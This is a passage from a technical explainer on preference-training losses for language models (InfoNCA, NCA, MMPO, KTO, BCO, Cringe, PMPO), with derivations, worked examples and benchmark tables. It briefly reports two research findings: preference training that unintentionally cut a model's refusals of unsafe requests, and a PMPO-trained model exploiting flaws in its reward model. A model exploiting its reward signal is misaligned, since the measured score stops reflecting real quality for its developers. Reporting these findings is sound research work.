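| Target implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.39 |
| Target change in probability | × 1.22 | × 0.90 | × 4.00 |
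| Mismatch at the start | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mismatch once h = 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.23 |

UNA's mismatch is s − σ(h). Once the implicit reward reaches 0.3, DRO lowers the response's probability on both prompts, while UNA continues to raise it. On the harder prompt, DRO lowers the probability because the policy has overshot DRO's target, and it also lowers V(x) slightly, towards 0.5. The gap between the two methods' targets is far wider at β = 0.1, where DRO's targets are 7.4 and 0.37 times the original probability and UNA's is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times.

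Wang and colleagues tested UNA on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The researchers combined the ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence into one score. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, all four base models did better when trained on scores than on binary labels. Mistral 7B reached 37.3% accuracy with scores and 26.5% with binary labels, while Qwen 8B reached 53.5% and 39.6%. On a set of hard maths problems, three of the four models did slightly worse after training on scores than before.

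These gains may not all come from the finer feedback. After a search over settings, the version trained on scores used a learning rate six times the binary version's. The binary labels also weren't a coarser form of the same scores, because they recorded which response in a pair was preferred.

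## Losses for several scored responses to one prompt

A regression loss needs an estimate of the prompt baseline, which can come from the other responses if a dataset has several scored responses to the same prompt. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various language models and scored by GPT-4.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 8, 7, 6 and 3. To train with DPO, developers often keep the best response and a random one of the other three, as the makers of the open chat model Zephyr did. This uses only one of the six possible comparisons and discards the scores, so a pair scoring 8 and 7 counts the same as a pair scoring 8 and 3. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* proposes two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that use every response and its score. Both adapt noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a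 statistical model by training it to distinguish real data from noise.

### InfoNCA picks one response out of the group

Suppose one of K responses to a prompt x came from the ideal policy π* and the rest came from the reference model. Before the scores are considered, each response is equally likely to be the one from π*. The scores then determine the probability that response i came from π*.

1. If response i came from π*, the probability of the whole group is π*(y_i|x) times the product of π_ref(y_j|x) over the other responses.
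2. Multiply and divide by π_ref(y_i|x). The result is the ratio π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times a product over all K responses, which is the same for every i.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i is the odd one out is therefore its ratio divided by the sum of all K ratios.
4. Each ratio equals exp(R_i/T)/Z(x), where R_i is the score of response i. Z(x) cancels.

The answer is

q_i = exp(R_i/T) / Σ_j exp(R_j/T)

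This function is a softmax. The temperature T takes the place of β in the formula for the ideal policy because the loss uses β separately in the implicit reward. The values q_i are called soft labels because they spread the credit over all the responses instead of giving it all to one.

The policy's own prediction, p_i, is the same function of its implicit rewards, exp(h_i)/Σ_j exp(h_j). InfoNCA is the cross-entropy between the two:

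−Σ_i q_i log p_i

The loss is lowest when every implicit reward equals R_i/T plus a constant for the prompt. This gives the optimal policy for a regularisation strength of βT. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) uses a loss of the same form, but takes the labels from human preferences over the whole list.

DPO is the special case with two responses and T close to zero. The better response's label then approaches 1 and the other's approaches 0, so the loss becomes −log [exp(h_w)/(exp(h_w) + exp(h_l))], which equals −log σ(h_w − h_l).

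The NCA paper's default temperature, 0.01, is already close to this limit. On a scale of 0 to 10, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another gets a label about 22,000 times as large. The labels show which response is best and almost nothing else, so experiments at this setting are better evidence for the value of extra responses than for the value of graded scores.

### NCA judges each response separately

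For NCA, imagine a single response that came from either the ideal policy or the reference model, with even odds. The probability that it came from the ideal policy is π*/(π* + π_ref), or σ(log [π*/π_ref]). The policy's estimate is σ(h), and the cross-entropy is the sum of two averages:

- −log σ(h) over responses from the ideal policy
- −log σ(−h) over responses from the reference model

Nobody can sample from the ideal policy, but weighting each of the reference model's responses by exp(R/T)/Z(x) gives the same average. If the mean of exp(R_j/T) over the K responses stands in for Z(x), the weight of response i is K q_i. The loss for the prompt is then

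−Σ_i [ q_i log σ(h_i) + (1/K) log σ(−h_i) ]

The NCA loss is the classifier loss behind BCO without the reward shift, except that every response belongs to both classes, counting as desirable with weight q_i and as undesirable with weight 1/K. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use NCA for mathematical reasoning, partly because it has a separate term for each response, which lets them estimate with little computation which training pairs are worth an update.

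The negative gradient of the NCA loss with respect to h_i is q_i σ(−h_i) − σ(h_i)/K. It is zero at h_i = log(K q_i), so NCA, unlike InfoNCA, sets a specific target value of h_i for each response.

### Four scores and a cutoff for each prompt

The table applies both losses to the prompt with scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3, using T = 1 and β = 1.

| Score | Soft label q | q − 1/4 | NCA's target for h | Target change in probability |
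|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.662 | +0.412 | 0.97 | × 2.65 |
| 7 | 0.244 | −0.006 | −0.03 | × 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.090 | −0.160 | −1.03 | × 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.246 | −4.03 | × 0.02 |

In this example, any implicit rewards with gaps of 1, 1 and 3 between them minimize the InfoNCA loss. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, and InfoNCA's push on each response is q − 1/4. NCA's push is half that, so both losses start by raising the implicit reward of the best response and lowering the other three, although they hardly move the one for the response that scored 7.

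A response starts by moving up if its soft label exceeds 1/K, which happens exactly when

R_i > T log [ (1/K) Σ_j exp(R_j/T) ]

The right-hand side is the prompt baseline, estimated from the K responses and with T in place of β. It is 7.03 for this prompt. For a harder prompt whose responses score 7, 5, 4 and 4, it is 5.82, so both losses raise the response that scored 7. The cutoff therefore adapts to each prompt, whereas a dataset-wide cutoff would treat the two 7s alike. The cutoff also depends on the temperature T. At T = 2, the first prompt's cutoff falls to 6.67, and the losses raise its 7 too. At a temperature near zero, they raise only the best response.

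*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAIR, a loss for image generators that uses the difference between the softmax and 1/K directly as a weight. A squared penalty on the implicit rewards makes each image's target proportional to this weight. The weight is never below −1/K, so even a terrible image has a modest negative target, whereas NCA's target falls without limit as the score gets worse.

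The accuracy of the estimated baseline depends on the group of responses. The derivations assume that the reference model wrote them, but other models wrote UltraFeedback's. If all four responses to a prompt are far better than the reference model's usual output, the ideal policy would make all of them more likely. InfoNCA and NCA still start by making at least one less likely, unless all the scores are tied, because the soft labels average exactly 1/K. With only one response per prompt, as in a log where users rate single responses, the label and 1/K are both 1, so neither loss changes the policy.

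NCA's guarantee of reaching the ideal policy also requires β = 1, because with any other value, h is not the log ratio that the classifier is supposed to estimate. The chat experiments used β = 0.01 by default.

### Why the best response can become less likely

If all four implicit rewards in the example are 3 below NCA's targets, the best response's reward is −2.03, which makes the response about an eighth as likely as under the reference model. InfoNCA's loss stays at its minimum of 0.86 because the gaps between the rewards haven't changed, while NCA's loss rises from 1.10 to 2.61. A relative loss such as DPO or InfoNCA doesn't penalise a fall in the best response's probability as long as the probabilities of the other responses fall by the same factor.

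The DPO loss allows a preferred response to become less likely, and this can happen because responses share parameters in a neural network. An update that lowers the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a preferred response that resembles it. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, a DPO update would always make the preferred response more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it tends to be worse when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike.

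Training a model to prefer one response to another can make the preferred response less likely. In an experiment with one prompt and one-word answers, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The update follows the difference between the two words' vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the meaning that "No" and "Never" share, so the difference can point towards something unrelated or opposite. In a test on unsafe requests, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

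Displacement is often harmless, however. A model can improve while the probability of its preferred training responses falls, because the probability can move to paraphrases of those responses, or the fall can come from a few words. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed each token's probability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically about −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens are still likely.

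### How well NCA resists the fall

For a pair of responses and a temperature near zero, NCA becomes

−log σ(h_w) − ½ log σ(−h_w) − ½ log σ(−h_l)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select this version in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The first term prevents collapse because it grows whenever the preferred response becomes less likely. The guide credits the second and third terms instead, but both push implicit rewards down. The second term limits how high the preferred response's implicit reward rises, and it balances the first at h_w = log 2. With β = 1, the target is therefore double the preferred response's original probability.

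In the NCA paper's experiments, the preferred responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which shares authors with that paper, found the same pattern on reasoning problems and found that KTO behaved like NCA. When the team tried DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards fell without limit and training failed. The paper suggests that falling probabilities do more harm in reasoning than in chat, because correct solutions are a much smaller share of the possible answers. DPO scored below both NCA and KTO on the paper's benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

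An independent test on speech gives less support to the idea that output improves when the probability of preferred responses rises. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained speech generators to prefer expert speech to their own. The expert speech was either human recordings or the output of a stronger speech model. With human recordings and β = 0.1, NCA raised the probability of 96.0% of the expert samples they checked, while DPO did not raise it for any. The table gives results for the generator CosyVoice, which had a word error rate of 3.87% before this training.

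| Expert speech | Loss | Change in expert log-probability per token | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 4.59% |
| Human recordings | NCA | +0.033 | 3.76% |
| Stronger model | DPO | −0.318 | 3.27% |
| Stronger model | NCA | +0.038 | 3.62% |

With the stronger model as the expert, DPO made the expert speech much less likely but still produced clearer speech than NCA. Conversely, APO-zero, another loss that acts on each response separately, made human recordings more likely under a second generator but raised its error rate from 9.50% to 11.78%. NCA's clearest advantage was stability. When Vu and colleagues reduced β to 0.01 with human recordings, CosyVoice's error rate rose to 29.78% under DPO but was 3.67% under NCA.

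Several other remedies keep DPO. One adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred response, but *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that a term large enough to correct the problem fully also dominates the update. Cal-DPO, as described in *C2-DPO* (2025), adds the squared error between each implicit reward and the true reward, much as the regression losses do. Im and colleagues penalise changes in the pair's total probability, after adjusting for length. Razin and colleagues remove the training pairs whose two responses the model represents most similarly, which worked better in their safety tests than adding a supervised term.

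### Whether the extra responses help

The NCA paper tested whether mediocre responses are worth keeping by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. Every run kept the best response, but the number of others varied. MT-bench is a chat test scored by GPT-4, with scores shown here out of 100, and AlpacaEval gives a win rate.

| Responses per prompt | MT-bench, InfoNCA | MT-bench, NCA | AlpacaEval, InfoNCA | AlpacaEval, NCA |
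|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 |

All four scores were 0.4 to 2.5 points higher with four responses than with two. The best response was the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the weaker ones.

DPO can also use all four responses if a developer builds more pairs. The researchers tried pairing the best response with each of the others, and also tried all six possible pairs. On MT-bench's original ten-point scale, the three-pair version scored 7.22 and the six-pair version 7.38, compared with 7.34 for ordinary DPO, 7.52 for NCA and 7.63 for InfoNCA. Human judges, however, preferred the three-pair version to ordinary DPO 58.1% of the time, close to the figures for NCA (59.4%) and InfoNCA (56.9%), while they preferred the six-pair version only 48.1% of the time. The researchers attribute the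 advantage of their losses, NCA and InfoNCA, to the proofs that both converge to the ideal policy. But the proofs assume unlimited model capacity and responses from the reference model, and neither assumption held in these experiments.

### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

Margin Matching Preference Optimization, or MMPO, keeps the pairs but restores the gap between their scores. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that DPO treats every preference as certain. Its target probability that the preferred response is better is always 1, which the policy can match only with an infinite gap between implicit rewards. MMPO replaces the 1 with

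p = σ(γm)

where m is the difference between the two scores and γ sets how much one point counts. The loss is

−p log σ(h_w − h_l) − (1 − p) log σ(h_l − h_w)

and it is lowest when h_w − h_l = γm. With γ = 1.1, the value used for 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, scores of 8 and 7 give a target of 0.75, and scores of 8 and 3 give 0.996. The policy therefore learns a small preference in the first case and a strong one in the second.

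This loss is identical to InfoNCA with two responses and T = 1/γ. MMPO's temperature is about 0.9, while the NCA paper's default is 0.01, so MMPO is the better test of whether graded scores help. Like InfoNCA, MMPO constrains only the difference between implicit rewards, so both responses can still become less likely.

Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a set of Reddit replies scored by users' votes. The table gives MT-bench scores out of 10.

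| Training | 2B, UltraFeedback | 2B, SHP | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.73 | 4.73 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 6.09 | 5.13 | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| MMPO | 6.10 | 5.57 | 7.53 | 7.23 |

The gains are largest on SHP, where a difference of a few votes may mean nothing. For two replies with 142 and 140 votes, the DPO model gave the first a 96% chance of being better, and the MMPO model gave it 69%. MMPO also raised the 7B model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, from 73.0% to 75.6%, although accuracy fell on the safety questions. In the third epoch, the DPO model's implicit reward gaps grew sharply and its MT-bench score dropped, while the MMPO model's score improved.

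Softening every target by the same amount gave the 7B model 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below ordinary DPO, which suggests that the size of each gap matters. But MMPO's 0.13-point gain over DPO on that dataset is weak evidence. Removing only the 6% of pairs with tied scores lowered DPO's score by 0.47, so small changes to the data can affect the score far more than MMPO did. The researchers also chose which checkpoints to report based on the checkpoints' MT-bench scores.

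Kim and colleagues sketch, but don't test, a version for KTO that weights each example by σ(score − median score). With a median of 6, a response scoring 8 would have a weight of 0.88 and one scoring 6 a weight of 0.5. If the same formula were used for the undesirable class, a response scoring 3 would have a weight of only 0.05, so the worst responses would count least. Reversing the sign for that class would fix this, but the weights would still depend on one median for the whole dataset, not on the other responses to the same prompt.

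## Classes that are unequal in size, drawn from different prompts, or missing

In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single responses, the two classes rarely match in size or subject. One class may be missing, for instance if a product has a button for reporting bad answers but none for praising good ones. KTO and BCO will run on such data, but the imbalance affects which responses they make more likely.

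### How class sizes and weights move the boundary

Suppose a dataset has n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, and the loss multiplies each example by its class weight, λ_D or λ_U. Take a group of responses that the policy can't tell apart, which makes up a fraction p_D of the desirable class and p_U of the undesirable class. If u is their distance from the reference point, their total cross-entropy is

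−λ_D n_D p_D log σ(u) − λ_U n_U p_U log σ(−u)

The derivative is zero when λ_D n_D p_D σ(−u) = λ_U n_U p_U σ(u). Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, the loss is lowest at

u = log(p_D/p_U) + log[λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U)]

The left term is the evidence about these particular responses. The right term is the same for every response because it depends only on the class sizes and weights. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and equal weights, it is log(1/10), or about −2.3. The best output for a response equally common in both classes is then −2.3, or a 9% chance of a thumbs-up. Setting λ_D to 10 cancels this shift.

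Changing the weights therefore has much the same effect as moving a score cutoff. If a share q of the labels on a response are thumbs-up, the loss favours a positive u when λ_D q exceeds λ_U (1 − q), or

q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights, the boundary is at 50% approval. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, it is at 9%, the average approval rate in a dataset with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down. Balancing the classes thus puts a response above the boundary if its approval rate is higher than the dataset's average, even if most users disliked it.

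KTO has the same boundary, but crossing it matters more because KTO's optimum is determined entirely by the class with more total weight. If 20% of users approve of a response, KTO keeps lowering its probability with equal weights but keeps raising it with λ_D = 10.

An ordinary classifier could absorb a constant shift of −2.3 in a bias term. KTO and BCO have no such term, because they calculate their reference points by formula instead of training them. The shift therefore pushes down logged responses in general, including good ones. BCO's published loss avoids this by averaging each class separately, so both classes count equally whatever their sizes.

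### KTO's rule for unequal classes

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights that satisfy

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, this means setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. Hugging Face gives a narrower range for the ratio of the desirable class's total weight to the undesirable class's, from 1 to 4/3, so λ_D would be at most about 13.3 here. Both ranges favor the desirable class only slightly. Under cross-entropy, a ratio of 1.5 would raise the optimal output by 0.41.

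Ethayarajh and colleagues found their range by experiment. They suggest it works because most benchmarks depend more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones. They say a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where bad outputs matter more. The general rule conflicts with the psychology behind KTO, since loss aversion would give more weight to the undesirable class.

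The ablations on Zephyr-SFT, which also varied λ_D, only partly support the rule. The classes were equal in size and λ_U was 1, so the ratio in the rule equals λ_D.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

On GSM8K and BBH, equal weights were best. A ratio of 1.33, which is within the rule's limits, lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, while a ratio of 0.75, which is outside them, lowered it by only 2.0. The results support avoiding ratios far from 1, but a developer with an unusual task would do better to test several ratios than to rely on the exact limits.

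The same researchers also tested KTO on classes of very different sizes. They split preference pairs into desirable and undesirable examples, discarded a random share of the desirable ones, and trained Llama-7B on the rest. At the extreme, they discarded 90%, leaving about one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, and set λ_D to 13.33. GPT-4 still judged the model to be at least as good as one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

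DPO was a fairly weak baseline, because in the same paper's earlier comparison, preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over supervised fine-tuning. The experiment is better evidence that KTO can tolerate a shortage of desirable examples than that it beats DPO. A large weight also amplifies mistaken labels, an effect the experiment didn't measure. At a weight of 13.33, one accidental thumbs-up has about as much influence as 13 thumbs-down.

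In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairs entirely. They used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, but kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model's win rate against the responses used for supervised fine-tuning was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.6 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance, but KTO did nearly as well without the pairs.

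### When the two classes come from different prompts

Discarding examples at random leaves both classes with roughly the same mix of prompts. In feedback from real users, the mix differs between the classes. In a preprint of the BCO paper, Jung and colleagues describe a chatbot that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up come mostly from writing requests and its thumbs-down mostly from coding requests.

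Suppose users leave 500 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down. Of the thumbs-up, 400 are on writing and 100 on code. Of the thumbs-down, 100 are on writing and 400 on code. A classifier that uses only the topic is right 80% of the time, and its average cross-entropy is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for giving each label a probability of 50%. It hasn't learned what separates good code from bad.

The formula for the best output shows where the topic enters. The term log(p_D/p_U) is the sum of two parts:

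- the log of how much more common the prompt is in the desirable class than in the undesirable class
- the log of how much more common the response is among desirable responses to that prompt than among undesirable ones

The prompt's part is about +1.39 for writing and −1.39 for code. It should have no effect, because the ideal policy doesn't depend on the overall level of reward on a prompt. But the loss acts on the sum of the parts. On coding prompts, it lowers the probability of most logged responses, including decent ones, and some of that probability can shift to unrated text.

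BCO's correction, which Jung and colleagues call underlying distribution matching, changes the weights on the thumbs-down examples.

1. A small embedding model with 137 million parameters turns each prompt into a vector.
2. A logistic regression learns to predict from the vector whether the prompt comes from the thumbs-up or the thumbs-down data. It never sees the response.
3. The loss on each thumbs-down example is multiplied by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up, p(up|x)/p(down|x).

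These odds estimate the density ratio, which is a prompt's frequency in the thumbs-up data divided by its frequency in the thumbs-down data. In the example, the weights give the thumbs-down examples the same mix of topics as the thumbs-up ones.

| Topic | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight per thumbs-down | Thumbs-down after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Code | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |

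Topic alone no longer predicts the label, so the policy can reduce the loss only by separating good responses from bad responses to the same kind of prompt.

The correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in their prompts, so that for any given prompt, the good and bad responses that users could have rated follow the same distribution in both. The assumption fails if, for example, most of the complaints about code date from an older version of the chatbot.

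It also assumes that the classes are equal in size. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|up)/p(x|down) = [p(up|x)/p(down|x)] × [p(down)/p(up)]

and the preprint drops the last factor by setting both class probabilities to one half. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, the dropped factor is 10, so each thumbs-down has a tenth of the weight it should have. Under cross-entropy, this would raise the best outputs by 2.3. A developer can restore the factor, or train the prompt classifier on equal numbers from each class.

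Even when the assumptions hold, the correction makes the 400 complaints about code count as only 100, although they are the best evidence of what the chatbot needs to improve. If users never praised code, those complaints would count for almost nothing. The few complaints about writing each count four times, which makes them more influential and noisier.

### Tests of BCO's correction

Jung and colleagues tested the correction by controlling how many prompts the two classes shared. They used two kinds of prompt from UltraFeedback, users' conversations with ChatGPT (ShareGPT) and instructions for standard language tasks (FLAN). Each shared prompt had both a chosen and a rejected response in the training set. The remaining desirable examples all came from ShareGPT, and the remaining undesirable ones from FLAN. They trained StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged its responses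 to 300 prompts of each kind.

When only 25% of the data came from shared prompts, KTO and BCO without the correction made the model worse on FLAN than before this training, while BCO with the correction still improved it. This fits the explanation, since most FLAN examples in the training data were rejected responses. The ShareGPT results fit it less well, because the correction helped most when many prompts were shared, which is when the two classes differ least and the correction should matter least.

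A more realistic test used only the UltraFeedback responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A helpfulness score of 5 counted as a thumbs-up, and any lower score counted as a thumbs-down. Conversational prompts were balanced between the two labels, but FLAN and question-answering prompts had far fewer thumbs-up than thumbs-down. The table gives StableLM-2's win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses.

| Training | Win rate |
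|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| Cross-entropy with reward shift | 13.75% |
| Cross-entropy with distribution matching | 14.84% |
| Both, with one prompt classifier | 14.60% |
| Both, with eight prompt classifiers | 16.16% |

Much of the gain depended on averaging eight classifiers, each trained on a different split of the data. With a single classifier, adding the correction to the reward shift improved the result by less than a point. A poor estimate of the density ratio can apparently remove most of the benefit.

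Jung and colleagues also tried a reversed correction that reweights the thumbs-up examples to match the thumbs-down prompts. In the example above, this would emphasize code. It gave the best result on data from Llama-2-7B-chat, but on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data it did worse than no correction. Which class to reweight therefore seems to depend on the data.

### What is missing when there is only one class

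When only desirable responses are available, minimising −log π(y|x) over them is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of the examples. Training on undesirable responses alone has no such end point, because their log-probability can fall without limit. The labels also don't indicate which responses should become more likely instead.

Hugging Face reports that users have successfully run KTO with only desirable or only undesirable data, and advises a conservative learning rate when all the data is undesirable. KTO's gradient shrinks as an undesirable response's implicit reward falls, which slows the fall, but the loss still doesn't specify which responses should become more likely instead.

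An older method, unlikelihood training, penalises each unwanted token by −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that irrelevant tokens gain along with good ones, and that the loss can promote a token it is meant to suppress. For example, if the loss penalises two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty on the first raises the second's score by 0.15, while the second's own penalty lowers it by only 0.10.

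### The Cringe loss chooses a replacement

The Cringe loss deals with this by naming a replacement for every unwanted token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, apply ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the desirable responses. For each token in an undesirable response, the method does the following:

1. Take the k tokens that the model scores highest at that position, leaving out the unwanted one.
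2. Sample one of them, with the likelier tokens more likely to be picked.
3. Compare its score, s⁺, with the unwanted token's score, s⁻, using the loss log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

If the unwanted token scores 3 and the sampled one 2, the loss is 1.31. Once the unwanted token's score falls to 0, the loss is 0.13 and has little further effect on the scores. The total loss is the loss on the desirable class plus α times the loss on the undesirable class. It uses no reference model.

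The replacement comes from the model's own predictions, so it may be as bad as the token it replaces. The loss also penalises every token in a bad response, including harmless ones such as "the". Adolphs and colleagues train in rounds, which can correct some of these errors. After each round, a classifier trained on the original labels labels the model's new responses, which are added to the training data for the next round. In tests on avoiding toxic replies, avoiding contradictions and open-ended conversation, one round of training beat most of the alternatives, and several rounds did best overall.

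Later results were more modest. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) split the preference pairs in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, into good and bad responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The Cringe loss raised the win rate from 36.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.9% after one round and 47.7% after two. DPO reached 50.2% in one round. A pairwise version of the Cringe loss, which fades out once the preferred response is much more likely than the rejected one, reached 52.0% after one round and 54.7% after two.

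Xu and colleagues saw no sign that training without a KL penalty degraded the model. But their data always included desirable responses, and supervised fine-tuning on those helps keep the policy stable.

### Why rejected responses need an anchor

Without desirable responses, that support has to come from another source, and *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference model can provide it. The paper's method, PMPO, adapts an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, MPO, to preferences.

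The target is the reference model with its bad responses filtered out. Let b(x,y) be the probability that a rater rejects a response, and let ρ be the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that raters reject. The target distribution is then

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (1 − b(x,y)) / (1 − ρ)

Fitting the policy to q is simple with desirable responses, because accepted responses from the reference model are samples from q. The following steps express the same goal in terms of rejected responses.

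1. Fitting the policy to q means maximising the average of log π(y|x) under q. Multiplying by 1 − ρ turns this into the average of (1 − b) log π(y|x) over the reference model's responses.
2. Split this into the average of log π minus the average of b log π.
3. The average of log π over the reference model's responses equals −KL(π_ref || π) plus a constant.
4. The average of b log π equals ρ times the average of log π over rejected responses.
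5. Dropping the constant and dividing by ρ gives the quantity to maximise:

−(average of log π over rejected responses) − (1/ρ) KL(π_ref || π)

The KL term follows directly from the algebra. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and raters reject only C. Then ρ = 0.2 and the KL term has a weight of 5. The best policy gives A 62.5%, B 37.5% and C 0%, which is the reference model with C removed. Without the KL term, the objective is just −log π(C|x), which has no maximum, and a policy that writes gibberish can score as well as one that writes A.

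This divergence, KL(π_ref || π), reverses the order of the two models in the usual regularised objective. It is an average over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives very low probability to responses the reference model often writes. This suits a method meant to remove the rejected responses and keep the rest.

The exact weight, 1/ρ, varies by prompt. It is 10 if raters reject 10% of the responses and 1.25 if they reject 80%. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a constant, written here as κ because their symbol, β, already denotes a different quantity in the implicit reward. Their default for training on rejected responses alone is 2, which is exact when raters reject half of the responses. On easier prompts, where raters reject fewer than half, this default protects the acceptable responses less than the exact weight would.

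The full method combines both classes and maximises

α (average of log π over accepted responses) − (1 − α) (average of log π over rejected responses) − κ KL(π_ref || π)

PMPO uses only accepted responses when α is 1 and only rejected ones when α is 0. Estimating its KL term well requires comparing the full next-token distributions of the trained model and the reference model, along responses sampled from the reference model, whereas KTO needs only the probabilities of the logged responses.

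### PMPO with one class or both

Experiments on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, matched the theory. When training used only accepted actions, the value of κ hardly mattered. With only rejected actions, learning required κ above about 1, and training without the KL term could quickly collapse. With both, the best results across all tasks required κ of at least about 0.5.

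These thresholds are consistent with a comparison of total weights. The KL term raises log-probabilities with a total weight of κ, and the term for rejected responses lowers them with a total weight of 1 − α. If there are no accepted responses and κ is less than 1 − α, the net effect is to lower log-probabilities.

The clearest results come from a robot that stacks objects. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The table shows the average reward for each combination of training signals. "Imitation" means copying all 140,000 attempts, which serves the same purpose as the KL term.

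| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

The rejected actions were far more useful than the accepted ones because they showed which parts of the larger dataset the robot should not copy. The researchers say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

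The language experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. The two that a reward model scored highest counted as accepted, and the other two as rejected. The model improved with either class alone, provided κ was above 1 when only rejected responses were used. With both classes, it learned fastest and was competitive with DPO, but it was also quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its win rate against the original Gemma, as judged by GPT-4, began to fall midway through training, although the reward model's scores had been good.

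This setup is easier than learning from a log of user votes. Ranking four responses to each prompt produces two classes of equal size, drawn from the same prompts, with a cutoff that adapts to each prompt. The test therefore doesn't show how PMPO would handle the mismatches that BCO's correction addresses.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) report a result on mathematical reasoning that seems to contradict PMPO's theory. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each training problem and trained it only on the wrong ones, with no KL penalty. The table compares this with training only on right answers and with PPO, which uses both. Accuracy with one try is the average chance that an answer is right. With 256 tries, a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is right.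 MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

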